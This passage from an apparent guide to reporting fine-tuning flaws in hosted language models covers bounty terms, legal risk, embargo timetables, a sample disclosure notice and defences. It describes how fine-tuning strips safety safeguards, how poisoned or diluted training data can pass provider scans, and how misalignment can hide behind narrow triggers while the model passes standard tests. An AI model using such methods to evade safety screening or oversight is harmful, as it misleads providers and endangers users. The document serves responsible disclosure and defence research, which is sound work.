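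Joining a private bounty for another purpose carries a further risk for someone who already has a fine-tuning finding. Anthropic's NDA covers details of its safeguards and information about the models under test. If the person later publishes an analysis of how fine-tuning weakens similar safeguards, the company may argue that some of it came from the programme. Dated notes made before signing would help to show that the work came first, but it is simpler to publish the earlier work before joining or have the company agree in writing that the NDA does not cover it.

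The second complaint is that grading is private. Anthropic sets the size of each reward using an internal rubric, at its "sole criteria and discretion". Gleave and Barton-Cooper argue that companies have an incentive to understate severity, because acknowledging a jailbreak undermines their safety claims. They want each company to publish a rubric that an outside expert could apply, and ideally to allow appeals. A company could reasonably object that a detailed biological rubric would show attackers which answers are valuable. This objection is weak for broad misalignment, because the usual test questions are already public and a rubric could specify just a rate of misaligned answers, a set of questions and a comparison with untuned models.

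They also complain that reports go unanswered, and suggest that fear of liability may be one cause. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company's written record of a risk could later help someone prove the company was negligent. This gives companies a motive not to acknowledge reports, but we have no evidence that it explains SpaceXAI's silence, and an understaffed safety team would produce the same result. Ignoring a detailed report is also a legal risk, since the finder can prove they sent it.

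Gleave and Barton-Cooper go too far when they say that a researcher outside the private bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak that reveals how to make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic's public form and its address for model issues both accept reports about biological threats. Still, Gleave and Barton-Cooper say they have needed personal contacts to get attention for their findings, and most finders have no such contacts.

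### Usage policies, account bans and the law

A finder usually encounters the provider's usage policy before any law. Gleave and Barton-Cooper point out that probing for harmful outputs breaks developers' policies. How much this matters depends on the experiment. Tuning a model on ordinary code and asking it everyday questions probably breaks no rule, even if the answers are vile, but uploading openly harmful examples to remove safeguards very likely breaks one. A test of poisoned data falls in between, and the finder should run it only on their own account, because both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid interfering with anyone else's.

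The most likely penalty is a ban, which is more serious in hosted fine-tuning than in most security research. The tuned models exist only on the provider's computers, so a finder who loses the account also loses the main evidence. Before sending a report, the finder should save the training files, job identifiers, settings, safety-test results and every scored answer. However, Anthropic's research guidelines forbid testers from keeping data they collect. The rule seems aimed at customer data exposed by a security flaw, but a strict reading could include model answers, so a finder who relies on those guidelines should ask Anthropic to confirm that the rule does not cover these answers.

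Computer-misuse law is a more remote risk for customers who use their own accounts. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what is authorised, and violations can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer who uses an ordinary fine-tuning account for a forbidden purpose has probably breached a contract but not committed a hacking offence. Someone who opens a new account after a ban may be at greater risk, because the provider has withdrawn permission.

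In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it refers to testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability". A finder who has concluded that accidental misalignment is not a security vulnerability may therefore be less protected by it. Other countries have their own rules. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes unauthorised access a crime.

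A provider's safe harbour reduces these risks but leaves gaps. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but it decides whether the finder acted in good faith. It does not promise to keep the finder's account open, and it cannot prevent a prosecution or a claim by somebody else. The policy does not cover third parties' systems, so it would not protect a finder who tested Claude on Bedrock from legal action by Amazon.

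It is also doubtful whether Anthropic's promise covers research on model behaviour, which the same rules put out of scope. Gleave and Barton-Cooper raise this as a general problem with excluding jailbreaks from security programmes. OpenAI's earlier Bugcrowd rules explicitly extended safe harbour to research on model issues, although OpenAI paid nothing for reports of them. That arrangement is much better for the finder of a fine-tuning flaw, if the current rules keep it.

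Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of the rest. This implies that only about one in five of the 264 companies offers safe harbour.

Researcher access programmes can help pay for experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given outside researchers free credits to use their models, but these credits do not in themselves waive the usage policy. Anthropic's model safety bounty gives participants free access to a model for authorised attacks, but this access comes with the NDA and covers only the programme's work.

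Someone planning to study safeguard removal should ask the provider for written permission that identifies the account, the kind of training data and the tests. However, the provider then learns about the work before there are results, and may ask for control over publication in return for permission. Permission is probably not worth these drawbacks for experiments with ordinary data and harmless questions.

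### What to check before signing or submitting

A finder who discovers accidental misalignment is usually best off writing to the provider's address for model issues without signing anything, since the private bounties would refuse the finding. Poisoned data may justify trying a paid programme, particularly if the report shows an attack on a customer. In either case, the finder should settle the following points first.

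- **Does the scope include behaviour caused by fine-tuning?** If it is unclear, the finder can ask a general question before revealing the result. Anthropic invites questions about whether planned research fits its policy.
- **When does confidentiality end?** A duty to wait for written permission has no natural limit if the provider never replies. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but sets no deadline for its own confirmation. The finder should also ask whether the duty survives if the company rejects the report as out of scope.
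- **Who else may know?** Co-authors, journal reviewers, affected customers, regulators and other providers may all count as third parties. A university researcher may be unable to accept terms that prevent a student from submitting a thesis.
- **Does the agreement cover work done earlier or elsewhere?** The finder should keep the right to publish experiments on open-weight models, which need no help from the provider.
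- **What may the provider do with the submission?** Under its model safety bounty, Anthropic may use, share and publish submitted data indefinitely. A finder who wants credit for a dataset should have that agreed in writing.
- **Does safe harbour cover this experiment and this account?** If the promise applies only to in-scope vulnerabilities, the finder should assume that it does not cover model behaviour.
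- **Could the report look like a threat?** Both companies require reports to be unconditional, so a finder should never make silence depend on payment. Stating a planned publication date is different, and Anthropic's disclosure policy asks reporters to include any such plans.

The finder should save a dated copy of the terms. Anthropic applies the policy in force when it receives a report, even if the policy later changes, and a saved copy is the easiest way to prove what the terms were at that time.

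## Notifying the provider and agreeing an embargo

Several teams that removed safeguards through a hosted fine-tuning service told the provider before publishing, but none reported a complete fix by then. The team that discovered emergent misalignment released its training data and did not report giving advance notice. For accidental misalignment, a sensible compromise is to give the provider about two weeks before warning customers and about 45 days before releasing the training file.

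### Earlier fine-tuning findings

The early findings, from late 2023, concerned safeguard removal. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports in full the experiments that Henderson and colleagues later summarised for policymakers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues told OpenAI, which had given them research credits, about the findings before publishing in October. They warned that OpenAI might add defences as a result and that other researchers might then be unable to reproduce the work, but they thought safer models justified this.

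They also held back the harmful test prompts they had written and nearly all the models' answers, because some contained what might be real links to malicious websites. To let others check the findings, they also reported results on a public set of harmful prompts and planned to release their code, but not all the data needed for the attack.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues worked with OpenAI from the start on *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), as part of an exercise to find weaknesses in GPT-4. After they reported their findings, OpenAI began to filter some harmful training prompts, but the researchers' own training examples still got through when they published the paper in November.

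OpenAI was blocking that dataset by December, according to *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023). It had dealt with this one known file within weeks, but GPT-4's fine-tuning service was still open to all the attacks that Pelrine and colleagues described. In their 20 December post announcing the work, *We Found Exploits in GPT-4's Fine-tuning & Assistants APIs*, they said they hoped to help businesses decide what to deploy and to show developers where defences were lacking. The post doesn't mention any earlier notice to OpenAI, so it is unclear whether they gave any.

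*No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed record of a notice. The researchers removed safeguards from GPT-4o and Claude Haiku. They first told OpenAI on 17 January 2025, filed a formal security report on 23 January and received a bounty on 21 February. OpenAI's fine-tuning team and Anthropic both confirmed that they understood the flaw and gave permission to publish. The published paper explains the method and includes sample training data.

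The researchers' disclosure statement gives no dates for Anthropic and mentions no fix by either company, so permission to publish does not show that a flaw has been fixed. They also fine-tuned Claude through Amazon's cloud, but the statement does not mention a report to Amazon, which ran the service.

The main precedent for disclosing broad misalignment is the insecure-code experiment, which Betley and colleagues released as a preprint in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026. They made public the training data, code for open models, and instructions for repeating the work on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had given them computing credits through its researcher access programme, but the paper reports no prior notice to the company. A company that grants credits may know that a team is using its service without knowing what the team has found, so credits don't substitute for notice.

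Early release helped other researchers. By June 2025, other groups had produced emergent misalignment with bad medical, financial and legal advice, and a 90-day embargo would probably have delayed some of that work. However, private notice might have produced a defence sooner. According to *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, one referee asked the team to test possible defences or argue why none could work. OpenAI was well placed to help with that, and two weeks' notice would have given it the chance without delaying other researchers much.

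### The model-extraction precedent

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) shows what an embargo can achieve, although it concerns a different kind of flaw. The paper showed that an ordinary customer could work out part of a hosted model's weights by querying it. The flaw exposed the providers' trade secrets but did not affect the model's answers.

According to the accompanying web post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team thought of the method in 2020 but did not realise until October 2023 that it would work on commercial services. They built a working version in November and sent notices in December. After a standard 90-day period, Google changed its service, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024. The team published that month.

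Before publishing "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", the researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also told several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting any of its models' weights, checked the results with the company and then deleted the data. They also agreed not to publish the sizes of two GPT-3.5 models, which readers did not need to understand or test the method.

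This embargo worked well because the companies could act without retraining any models, and because the wait did little harm to customers, whose own products were not at risk. The companies limited how customers could combine two request options, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Some honest customers lost a useful feature as a result. Anthropic had never offered one of the options, so its service was not vulnerable.

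A poisoned training file that gets past a provider's scan is fairly similar to an ordinary software vulnerability, because the provider can block the file without changing the model. The provider may have no quick fix for accidental misalignment, so the comparison fits it poorly.

### Embargo lengths and their reasons

Security organisations disagree about how long an embargo should last. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* covers flaws that others report to it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cover flaws that the companies find in others' software, not reports about their own models. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, has a similar rule, which Willis (2025) explains.

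| Organisation | Time before publication | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, with or without a fix | Sooner for active attacks or especially serious threats; later if the remedy means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 30 more days for users to install a fix, if the company produces one in time |
| OpenAI | No fixed limit | Usually waits for consent, but may publish without it, for example if attackers are using the flaw or the company does not respond |
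| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | Its earlier policy still applies |
| Anthropic, reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others, or on release of a patch if sooner | 14 more days if the company is making progress; 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; usually a 30-day wait after a patch before full technical details |

CERT/CC (2000) introduced its 45-day disclosure limit on 9 October 2000 and still uses it. It considers this limit tough for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help. It publishes flaws even without a patch because researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication often feel they must go public themselves to force the company to act.

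Project Zero allows 90 days for developing a fix and an extra 30 for getting it to users. Willis argues that a flaw is fixed only when people have installed the update. Delays often begin before the update reaches users, when a supplier has a fix but the companies that build on its product have not yet included it. Since July 2025, Project Zero has therefore been trialling a policy of announcing each report within about a week. The announcement names the company, the product and the deadline but gives no technical details. The trial is still running, and on 3 November 2026 Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

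CERT/CC gives nearly the opposite advice in *Disclosure Timing*: "Don't tease." In its experience, a skilled person who knows which feature of a product has a flaw can often find it. The risk is higher when there is less to search. "macOS Frameworks", one of Project Zero's entries, covers a great deal of software. A named provider's upload scan is much smaller, so a finder should not announce a gap in one during an embargo.

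OpenAI and Anthropic have reached different conclusions about disclosure deadlines for software bugs found by AI. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI set no deadline because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly. Anthropic is shortening its deadlines. It refers to the pace and scale of AI discovery but does not explain the new figures. The most likely reason is that attackers can rediscover bugs faster, which is a good reason to shorten deadlines.

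The people who repair software may not keep up with the reports they receive. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some reports were probably recent, and Anthropic may not have heard of every patch. Still, volunteers who maintain open-source software have a much better claim to extra time than OpenAI or Google, which have paid staff and control their own services.

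### Which reasons apply to a hosted model

There is little reason to allow extra time after a fix to a hosted service, because customers have nothing to install. The main exceptions are customers who may need to retrain models they tuned before the fix, and customers who have exported the weights and must act for themselves. The delay that Willis describes could also occur with Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's Bedrock, if Anthropic had a remedy that Amazon had not yet applied.

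The time a provider needs depends on the remedy. OpenAI took weeks to block the dataset that Zhan and colleagues had used. Retraining the underlying model could take far longer, so it seems to be the kind of difficult change for which CERT/CC allows a later disclosure date. But a slow remedy justifies a long embargo only if secrecy protects people in the meantime, and secrecy doesn't protect them when misalignment is accidental.

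Withdrawing a service is technically quick, but it disrupts every business that relies on a tuned model. The provider would have to give those businesses some explanation, and one of them might well repeat it in public. An embargo can therefore give the provider time to prepare a warning and a replacement, but it probably cannot last long after the withdrawal.

The argument for a firm deadline is at least as strong for hosted models as for ordinary software, because only the provider can correct a hosted model, whereas outsiders can sometimes patch open-source software themselves. Outsiders also cannot see whether the provider is working on a fix, so without a deadline a finder would have little way to tell slow progress from none.

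These considerations favour different limits for different findings. For accidental misalignment, two weeks is long enough for a provider to check the result and draft a warning, and the finder can withhold the training file for longer if an attacker might plant it. For a poisoned file or a specific gap in the safeguards, the finder should usually withhold everything for 45 days. A 14-day extension would still fall within Transluce's 60-day limit. If safeguards weaken after training on ordinary data and nobody knows how to prevent it, two weeks' notice is enough, provided the finder publishes only the general result.

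### A sample notice

Suppose a finder has used a service from a fictional company, Example Cloud, to tune three models on code with unnoticed security holes. The models' misalignment rates are 12%, 20% and 28%. The finder sends this notice on Monday 11 January 2027.

> **Subject: Harmful answers from Example-1 after tuning on insecure code**
>
> We have found that tuning Example-1 on code with security holes can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. We used your public fine-tuning service and our own account.
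>
> We trained three models on 6,000 coding examples each. They gave misaligned answers to 12%, 20% and 28% of our test prompts, none of which concerned code. Three models that we trained on secure versions of the same code gave no misaligned answers. Nor did the untuned model. All six tuned models passed your safety tests.
>
> A customer whose own code has similar holes could deploy such a model without knowing it, and its users could receive dangerous advice. We know of no actual harm. An attacker might also plant this kind of code in a dataset, but we have not tested that. For now we regard this as a behavioural flaw and not a security vulnerability.
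>
> We list the six job identifiers below. Your investigators may open the training files and query the models. We attach the test questions, the scoring rules and every scored answer, including those we discarded as incoherent.
>
> Please acknowledge this report by 14 January and tell us by 21 January whether you can reproduce the result. On 25 January we plan to publish the result and the test questions, so that customers can check their models. On 25 February we plan to publish the full method and the training files. We will consider delaying the February release by up to 14 days if you have reproduced the result and have a dated plan for a fix. We may bring either date forward if someone exploits the flaw or the details leak.
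>
> We will send you each draft three days before publication. We will correct factual errors and include a statement from you if you wish. We are not asking for payment. We have not yet tested other providers' services, but will tell you if we find the same problem elsewhere.
>
> [Name, contact details and encryption key]

OpenAI's reports about other companies' software typically include a summary of the impact, the affected versions and steps to reproduce the flaw. The sample notice includes these and adds the control models and each run's misalignment rate, because the provider cannot judge the effect of training from a single answer.

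The job identifiers are particularly useful because a provider normally still has the training file and the tuned model. Its staff can use the identifiers to find and inspect both, so the finder doesn't have to email a file that an attacker could use. If the provider has deleted the training file, the finder can send an encrypted copy to a named person.

If the finder had instead shown that a poisoned file gets past the upload scan, the notice should drop the January publication and the report should lead with the attack. If a bounty programme's terms already bind the finder, the publication dates must fit those terms.

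### A dated timetable

| Date in 2027 | Day | Provider | Finder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 0 | Receives the notice | Saves a dated copy and all the evidence |
| 14 January | 3 | Acknowledges it and names a contact | Tries a second address if nobody has replied |
| 21 January | 10 | Says whether it can reproduce the result | Answers questions and corrects any error |
| 22 January | 11 | Checks the first draft | Sends the draft |
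| 25 January | 14 | Takes an interim measure, such as warning customers who have tuned models on code | Publishes the result and test questions |
| 15 February | 35 | Offers a fix for testing | Retests with new training runs |
| 22 February | 42 | Checks the second draft and asks for any extension | Sends the draft and decides on the extension |
| 25 February | 45 | Publishes its own account | Publishes the method, files and retest results |
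| 11 March | 59 | Reaches the end of any extension | Publishes if the February release was delayed |

Only a reply from a person should count as an acknowledgement. Ten days should be ample for reproduction, because the provider can rerun the original jobs on its own machines and score the models' answers to the finder's questions. If the provider trains three more models and finds no effect, the finder should postpone the first publication until both sides understand why.

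An interim measure does not have to fix the problem. The provider could warn customers, add deception to its safety tests or stop offering the model for fine-tuning. If it takes no such measure by 25 January, the finder's publication will warn customers instead.

CERT/CC accepts delay when a company is still making progress in good faith, when the potential harm is severe, or when important facts emerge late. In this example, the finder should extend the February date only if the provider has reproduced the result, warned customers and set a date for the fix. The extension should apply to the method and training files but never to the warning.

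The finder should publish early if attackers have discovered the flaw or are already using it. The same applies to accidental misalignment if a deployed model is already giving customers' users dangerous advice. CERT/CC also supports early release once every known user has a fix. A hosted provider could reach that point unusually quickly because it knows which customers have tuned which models.

Academic publication schedules are a poor basis for an embargo. *Nature* received the paper by Betley and colleagues on 18 April 2025 and published it almost nine months later. Had they kept their finding secret until publication, customers would not have learned of it until then. CERT/CC notes that researchers often time disclosures for security conferences. A finder with a conference date or submission deadline should mention it in the first notice, so the provider does not discover it halfway through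 the embargo.

### Silence and disputed severity

If the provider does not reply, the deadline should stand. CERT/CC typically counts its 45 days from the first attempt to contact a company, so a company gains no time by ignoring a report. When Anthropic reports a flaw and hears nothing for 15 days, it aims to refer the matter to an outside coordinator and still publish on schedule. A finder can do the same. Reminders should repeat the planned date and the evidence without becoming more threatening.

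A provider may also fail to reply because it never received the report. Before publishing, the finder should try another official address and, if possible, a named employee. Using a second channel makes it harder for the company to say that nobody saw the report.

Disputes over severity are harder to settle. When Anthropic reports a flaw in someone else's software, it generally defers to the maintainer on how serious the flaw is, unless it has credible evidence of active exploitation or some other exceptional reason not to. This makes sense for ordinary software because maintainers know how people use their product. A fine-tuning provider has similar knowledge, but it also has a commercial interest in a low rating and may be the only party that can see the relevant data.

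The two sides should first find out whether they disagree about the measurements or their importance. If they disagree about the measurements, they can agree on new questions, blind human scoring and fresh training runs. If both accept a rate of 20% but the provider considers it harmless, more tests will not resolve the disagreement, and the finder should publish the rate alongside the provider's explanation. CERT/CC similarly posts companies' statements even when they contradict its own assessment.

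A provider that denies a flaw exists loses most of its case for secrecy. CERT/CC lists denial among the reasons to publish early. If the provider says misalignment after tuning is expected behaviour, customers have good reason to know about it. The finder should still check whether the training file would help an attacker, because the provider may be wrong.

### Leaks and second finders

An embargo binds only the people who agreed to it. CERT/CC points out that attackers do not care about the agreed date, and that anyone else who notices the flaw can publish whenever they like. The finder should therefore have a short public warning ready from the first day, with the test questions and advice for customers.

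If details leak, the right response depends on what has leaked. A rumour that a service has a problem justifies publishing the warning at once, but not the training file. If the file itself is circulating, attackers already have it, and withholding it mainly hinders people who could build a defence. In either case, the finder should tell the provider before publishing, even if only a few hours before.

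The provider's own fix can reveal the flaw. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a plan that OpenAI proposed in October for critical flaws in widely used software. Those involved would reconsider the timetable if a public patch revealed the flaw, the flaw leaked, attackers exploited it, or stalled repairs increased the risk. In a fine-tuning service, customers may notice that the provider suddenly rejects files it used to accept or now reports test results for deception. An attacker could learn about the flaw from either change, so the finder and provider should agree beforehand what to say when the fix goes live.

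It is now normal in security work for more than one party to find the same flaw independently. The plan grew out of two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while another firm, Wiz, independently found and reported both. Separate teams could easily find the same flaw in a fine-tuning service too.

When two finders report the same flaw, the provider is often the only party that knows about both reports. It should ask each finder for permission to introduce them. They can compare results, share credit and choose one publication date, normally the earlier of the two already planned. If the second finder refuses to wait, the first should publish the customer warning when the second publishes. A second report suggests that attackers could find the flaw without much trouble, so the provider should not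 use it as a reason for a longer embargo.

### Other providers with the same flaw

A fine-tuning flaw may affect several services, but a finder should not assume that it does, because results vary greatly with the model, the data and the training method. If testing every service would cost too much, the finder can send each provider the method, list the services tested and say that the others are untested. Carlini and colleagues were right to notify companies that seemed safe, because a variant of the attack might have worked on them.

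It is best to notify all the providers on the same day and give them the same publication date, because a company that learns early may release a fix that exposes the others. When a flaw affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support it needs before the finding becomes public. Its *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* also argues that model developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Anyone who privately notifies one company should therefore tell it whether it may share the notice.

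Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. In OpenAI's October plan, early access depends on an organisation's role in protecting people, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep sensitive information safe. A finder can use the same tests. Amazon and Anthropic would both qualify for early notice of a flaw in a tuned Claude 3 Haiku. A small company that only resells access could usually wait for the public warning. If there are too many providers for the finder to manage, a coordinator can take over.

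One slow provider should not hold up everyone else indefinitely. If two companies have blocked a poisoned file by day 45 and a third has not, the finder can publish the finding and the defences that worked, but withhold the file for the 14-day extension. Customers of the third company then know enough to check their data, while attackers still lack the easiest way to exploit the gap.

### Requests for a veto

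Some providers will want to approve publication. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed statements for Kazdan and colleagues that each company had given "permission to publish". This caused no reported difficulty, but it implies that either company could have refused. A finder who has not signed an agreement or accepted programme terms that require permission should not ask for it, because asking may suggest that they need it.

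Carlini and colleagues sensibly obtained OpenAI's consent before extracting weights that belonged to the company. They also agreed to withhold two model sizes, which was reasonable because it protected specific information and left the finding intact. A finder might similarly agree to leave out another customer's data, or a prompt that still works on another service.

When OpenAI reports a flaw to another company, it usually waits for that company's consent before publishing. It reserves the right to publish without consent if the company does not respond, is unlikely to act, or has not acted diligently, and when publication is essential to protect the public interest. CERT/CC consults companies about publication dates but makes the final decision itself, based on the interests of the wider community. A finder can fairly propose the same terms when reporting a flaw to OpenAI.

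Anthropic has also relaxed one of its secrecy rules. Partners in Project Glasswing, which gives outside organisations access to its Mythos model for security work, previously had to keep their findings within the project. In May 2026 Anthropic began letting them share findings at their own discretion, including with the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure standards, according to Quartz (2026). Companies can evidently let outsiders decide whether to publish, even when the findings concern dangerous software flaws.

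If the provider demands a veto, the finder should reply in writing with a counter-offer. The finder can offer time to correct errors, space for a statement, the removal of specific dangerous details and one extension with a fixed end date, but should not let the provider change the conclusions, suppress the misalignment rate or delay publication until it is satisfied with its own fix. If the provider rejects every date, the finder should ask a coordinator for a second opinion and publish as planned unless that opinion reveals a serious danger the finder had missed.

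## What the provider can fix and how to check it

A provider can block a known training file within days or weeks. Several changes to the training process reduce broad misalignment by more than 90% in small open-weight models. But no published remedy removes it for every dataset, and some of the simplest only keep it from showing up on the usual test questions. A finder who is offered a fix during an embargo should retest it with different data and questions.

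The table lists the available measures in the order a provider could apply them. Providers publish few repair times, so the delays are estimates.

| Measure | Likely delay | Cost to honest customers | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account or job | Hours | Loss of every tuned model on the account | Other customers with similar data |
| Screen training data | Days or weeks for a known file; longer for a new kind of scan | Rejected files, often without a clear reason | Harmful datasets whose examples look harmless |
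| Change the training | Weeks to months | Slightly dearer training; some tasks become harder to teach | Misalignment in particular contexts; models tuned earlier |
| Test the tuned model before serving it | Days for new questions; weeks to set thresholds | Slower release and wrongly blocked models | Behaviour that the questions do not bring out |
| Monitor use | Days to weeks | Blocked replies and less privacy | Bad advice without obviously harmful words; exported models |
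| Withdraw the service | Hours in an emergency; months with fair notice | Loss of a working product | Exported weights and other providers' services |

### Suspending an account or job

Suspension suits cases where the customer deliberately removes safeguards, because the customer is the attacker. Stopping a job partway is technically simple. Microsoft already lets customers pause a job once it has completed one training step. Pausing saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that moment, which the customer can deploy if it passes a safety evaluation. A provider that stops a job because it suspects harm should therefore withhold the checkpoint too.

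When misalignment is accidental, suspending the customer punishes it for a problem it did not know about and does nothing about other customers with similar data. Suspending the finder is worse, because it may leave nobody outside the provider able to retest the fix. If the provider's rules require it to close the finder's account, it should offer a restricted test account instead.

### Screening the training data

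Blocking a reported file protects every customer who might upload it. OpenAI took only weeks to block the dataset that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2023. However, screening examples one at a time can miss a harmful dataset, because each example may look benign on its own (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025, *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*).

Removing only some of the bad examples can also make the flaw harder to notice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad ones. Misalignment appeared on their test prompts when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data. Yet Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers with only 5% insecure code when they asked for answers formatted as Python strings. A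 scan that cut insecure code from 75% to 5% of the data could therefore let the model pass the usual tests while some of the misalignment remained.

Stricter scans also reject harmless files. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a job that failed because the training data contained violence. The organisation needed this data to build a classifier. Microsoft had approved changes to the organisation's content filters for deployed models, but the training scan still blocked the file. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reported that OpenAI had rejected a dataset even though OpenAI's own moderation tool flagged nothing in it at a very sensitive setting. The customer could not find out what had triggered the block.

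The provider could handle insecure code more gently, by running an ordinary code-security scanner on the file and showing the customer the vulnerabilities it finds. An honest customer would have a reason to fix both the training data and its own software.

### Adding benign data

The simplest change to training is to add good examples, either after the customer's data or mixed in with it. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice, unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5%. Some other kinds of bad behaviour improved but did not fully return to their original levels.

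Dubiński and colleagues tried the same remedy with up to 10,000 helpful conversations. After the full 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When asked to answer as Python strings, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, mostly to two of the eight questions.

Mixing was much less effective against this hidden misalignment. When 20% of the data was insecure code, 31.2% of GPT-4.1's answers under the Python instruction were misaligned, an even higher rate than GPT-4o's. On the standard questions, GPT-4.1's rate never exceeded 2.1%, even with 90% insecure code.

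Another of their experiments shows how narrow the trigger can be. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Training on benign data after the customer's training therefore looks safer than mixing it into the customer's data. But the later training may weaken the skill the customer wanted to teach, so the provider would need to find an amount that removes the misalignment without undoing the customer's work.

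### Changing how the model learns

Kaczér and colleagues give the most useful comparison of training defences for a hosted service. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful datasets about code, law, medicine and security, then tested it on general questions. They also checked whether each defence stopped models from learning harmless tasks. The table shows misalignment rates averaged over the four datasets.

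| Defence | Misaligned answers | Main drawback in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | |
| Penalty for changing internal activations | 18.8% | No useful effect |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | Weak protection in this small model |
| Random safe examples, 5% extra | 2.2% | More incoherent answers than with selected examples |
| Penalty for changing predictions | 1.6% | Prevented the model from learning unfamiliar arithmetic rules |
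| Selected safe examples, 5% extra | 1.0% | More incoherent answers than with preventive steering |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | Prevented improvement in reinforcement fine-tuning |

**Selecting safe examples** starts with a pool of ordinary questions and good answers. The provider gives each answer to an aligned model and to several deliberately misaligned ones, and measures how poorly each model predicts it. This measure is called the loss, and a higher loss means a worse prediction. The score is

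s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where L_misaligned is the average loss of the misaligned models, L_aligned is the loss of the aligned model, and ε is a small number that prevents extreme scores. If the losses are 1.5 and 1.0, the score is about 0.5. The provider adds the examples with the highest scores, because a misaligned model would find them hardest to imitate. Kaczér and colleagues also excluded refusals, which had ranked highly but made the tuned models less coherent.

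**Preventive steering** comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. The provider asks a model the same questions under instructions to be evil and under instructions to be helpful, then averages the difference in its internal activations to get a direction, e, associated with evil behaviour. During training, the provider adds this direction to the activations, h, which become h + αe, where α sets the strength. This already pushes the model towards the unwanted trait, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change in that direction. The provider does not add αe when customers use the model.

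Preventive steering worked well in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers, but badly in reinforcement fine-tuning, where it learns from scores. In a small reinforcement experiment, ordinary training raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. With weak steering, accuracy stayed at 66%, and at the strength used in the main experiments, it fell to 38%. A provider could use steering for supervised fine-tuning and choose another defence for reinforcement fine-tuning.

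**Penalising changed predictions** keeps the tuned model close to the original. The loss becomes L_task + λD, where D measures the difference between the two models' predictions and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This protects against misalignment but can also block wanted changes. Kaczér and colleagues tested this by teaching a model new meanings for arithmetic symbols. After ordinary tuning, the model solved 30% of the problems at the easiest level with swapped symbols, but with the penalty it solved none. The same penalty did no harm when they taught a model to answer questions in Faroese, so a provider that checked only that task would have missed the problem.

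**Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to misbehave during training, such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant", and removes it afterwards. This is meant to make the model associate the bad examples with the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions could still bring the misalignment back. After such training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking", but the original model did not.

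Selected safe examples currently look like the best default for a hosted service because they worked across all four subjects and still let the model learn harmless tasks. But Kaczér and colleagues trained only once for each result in the main comparison, and their largest model had 32 billion parameters. They put each test question in three formats, which may have exposed some context-dependent misalignment, but the results of Dubiński and colleagues are a good reason to test this defence further.

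The defence also leaves the harmful behaviour that the model learns in the customer's own subject. After training on insecure code with selected safe examples, 53% of the model's answers to coding questions were misaligned, compared with 52% without the defence. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a success, because a defence should not interfere with what the customer is trying to teach. A customer who hadn't noticed the security flaws in its code would disagree. If the training data were poisoned, the defence would remove the misalignment in other subjects but leave the harmful behaviour in the customer's subject, which is the part most useful to an attacker.

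### Blocking internal features and stopping early

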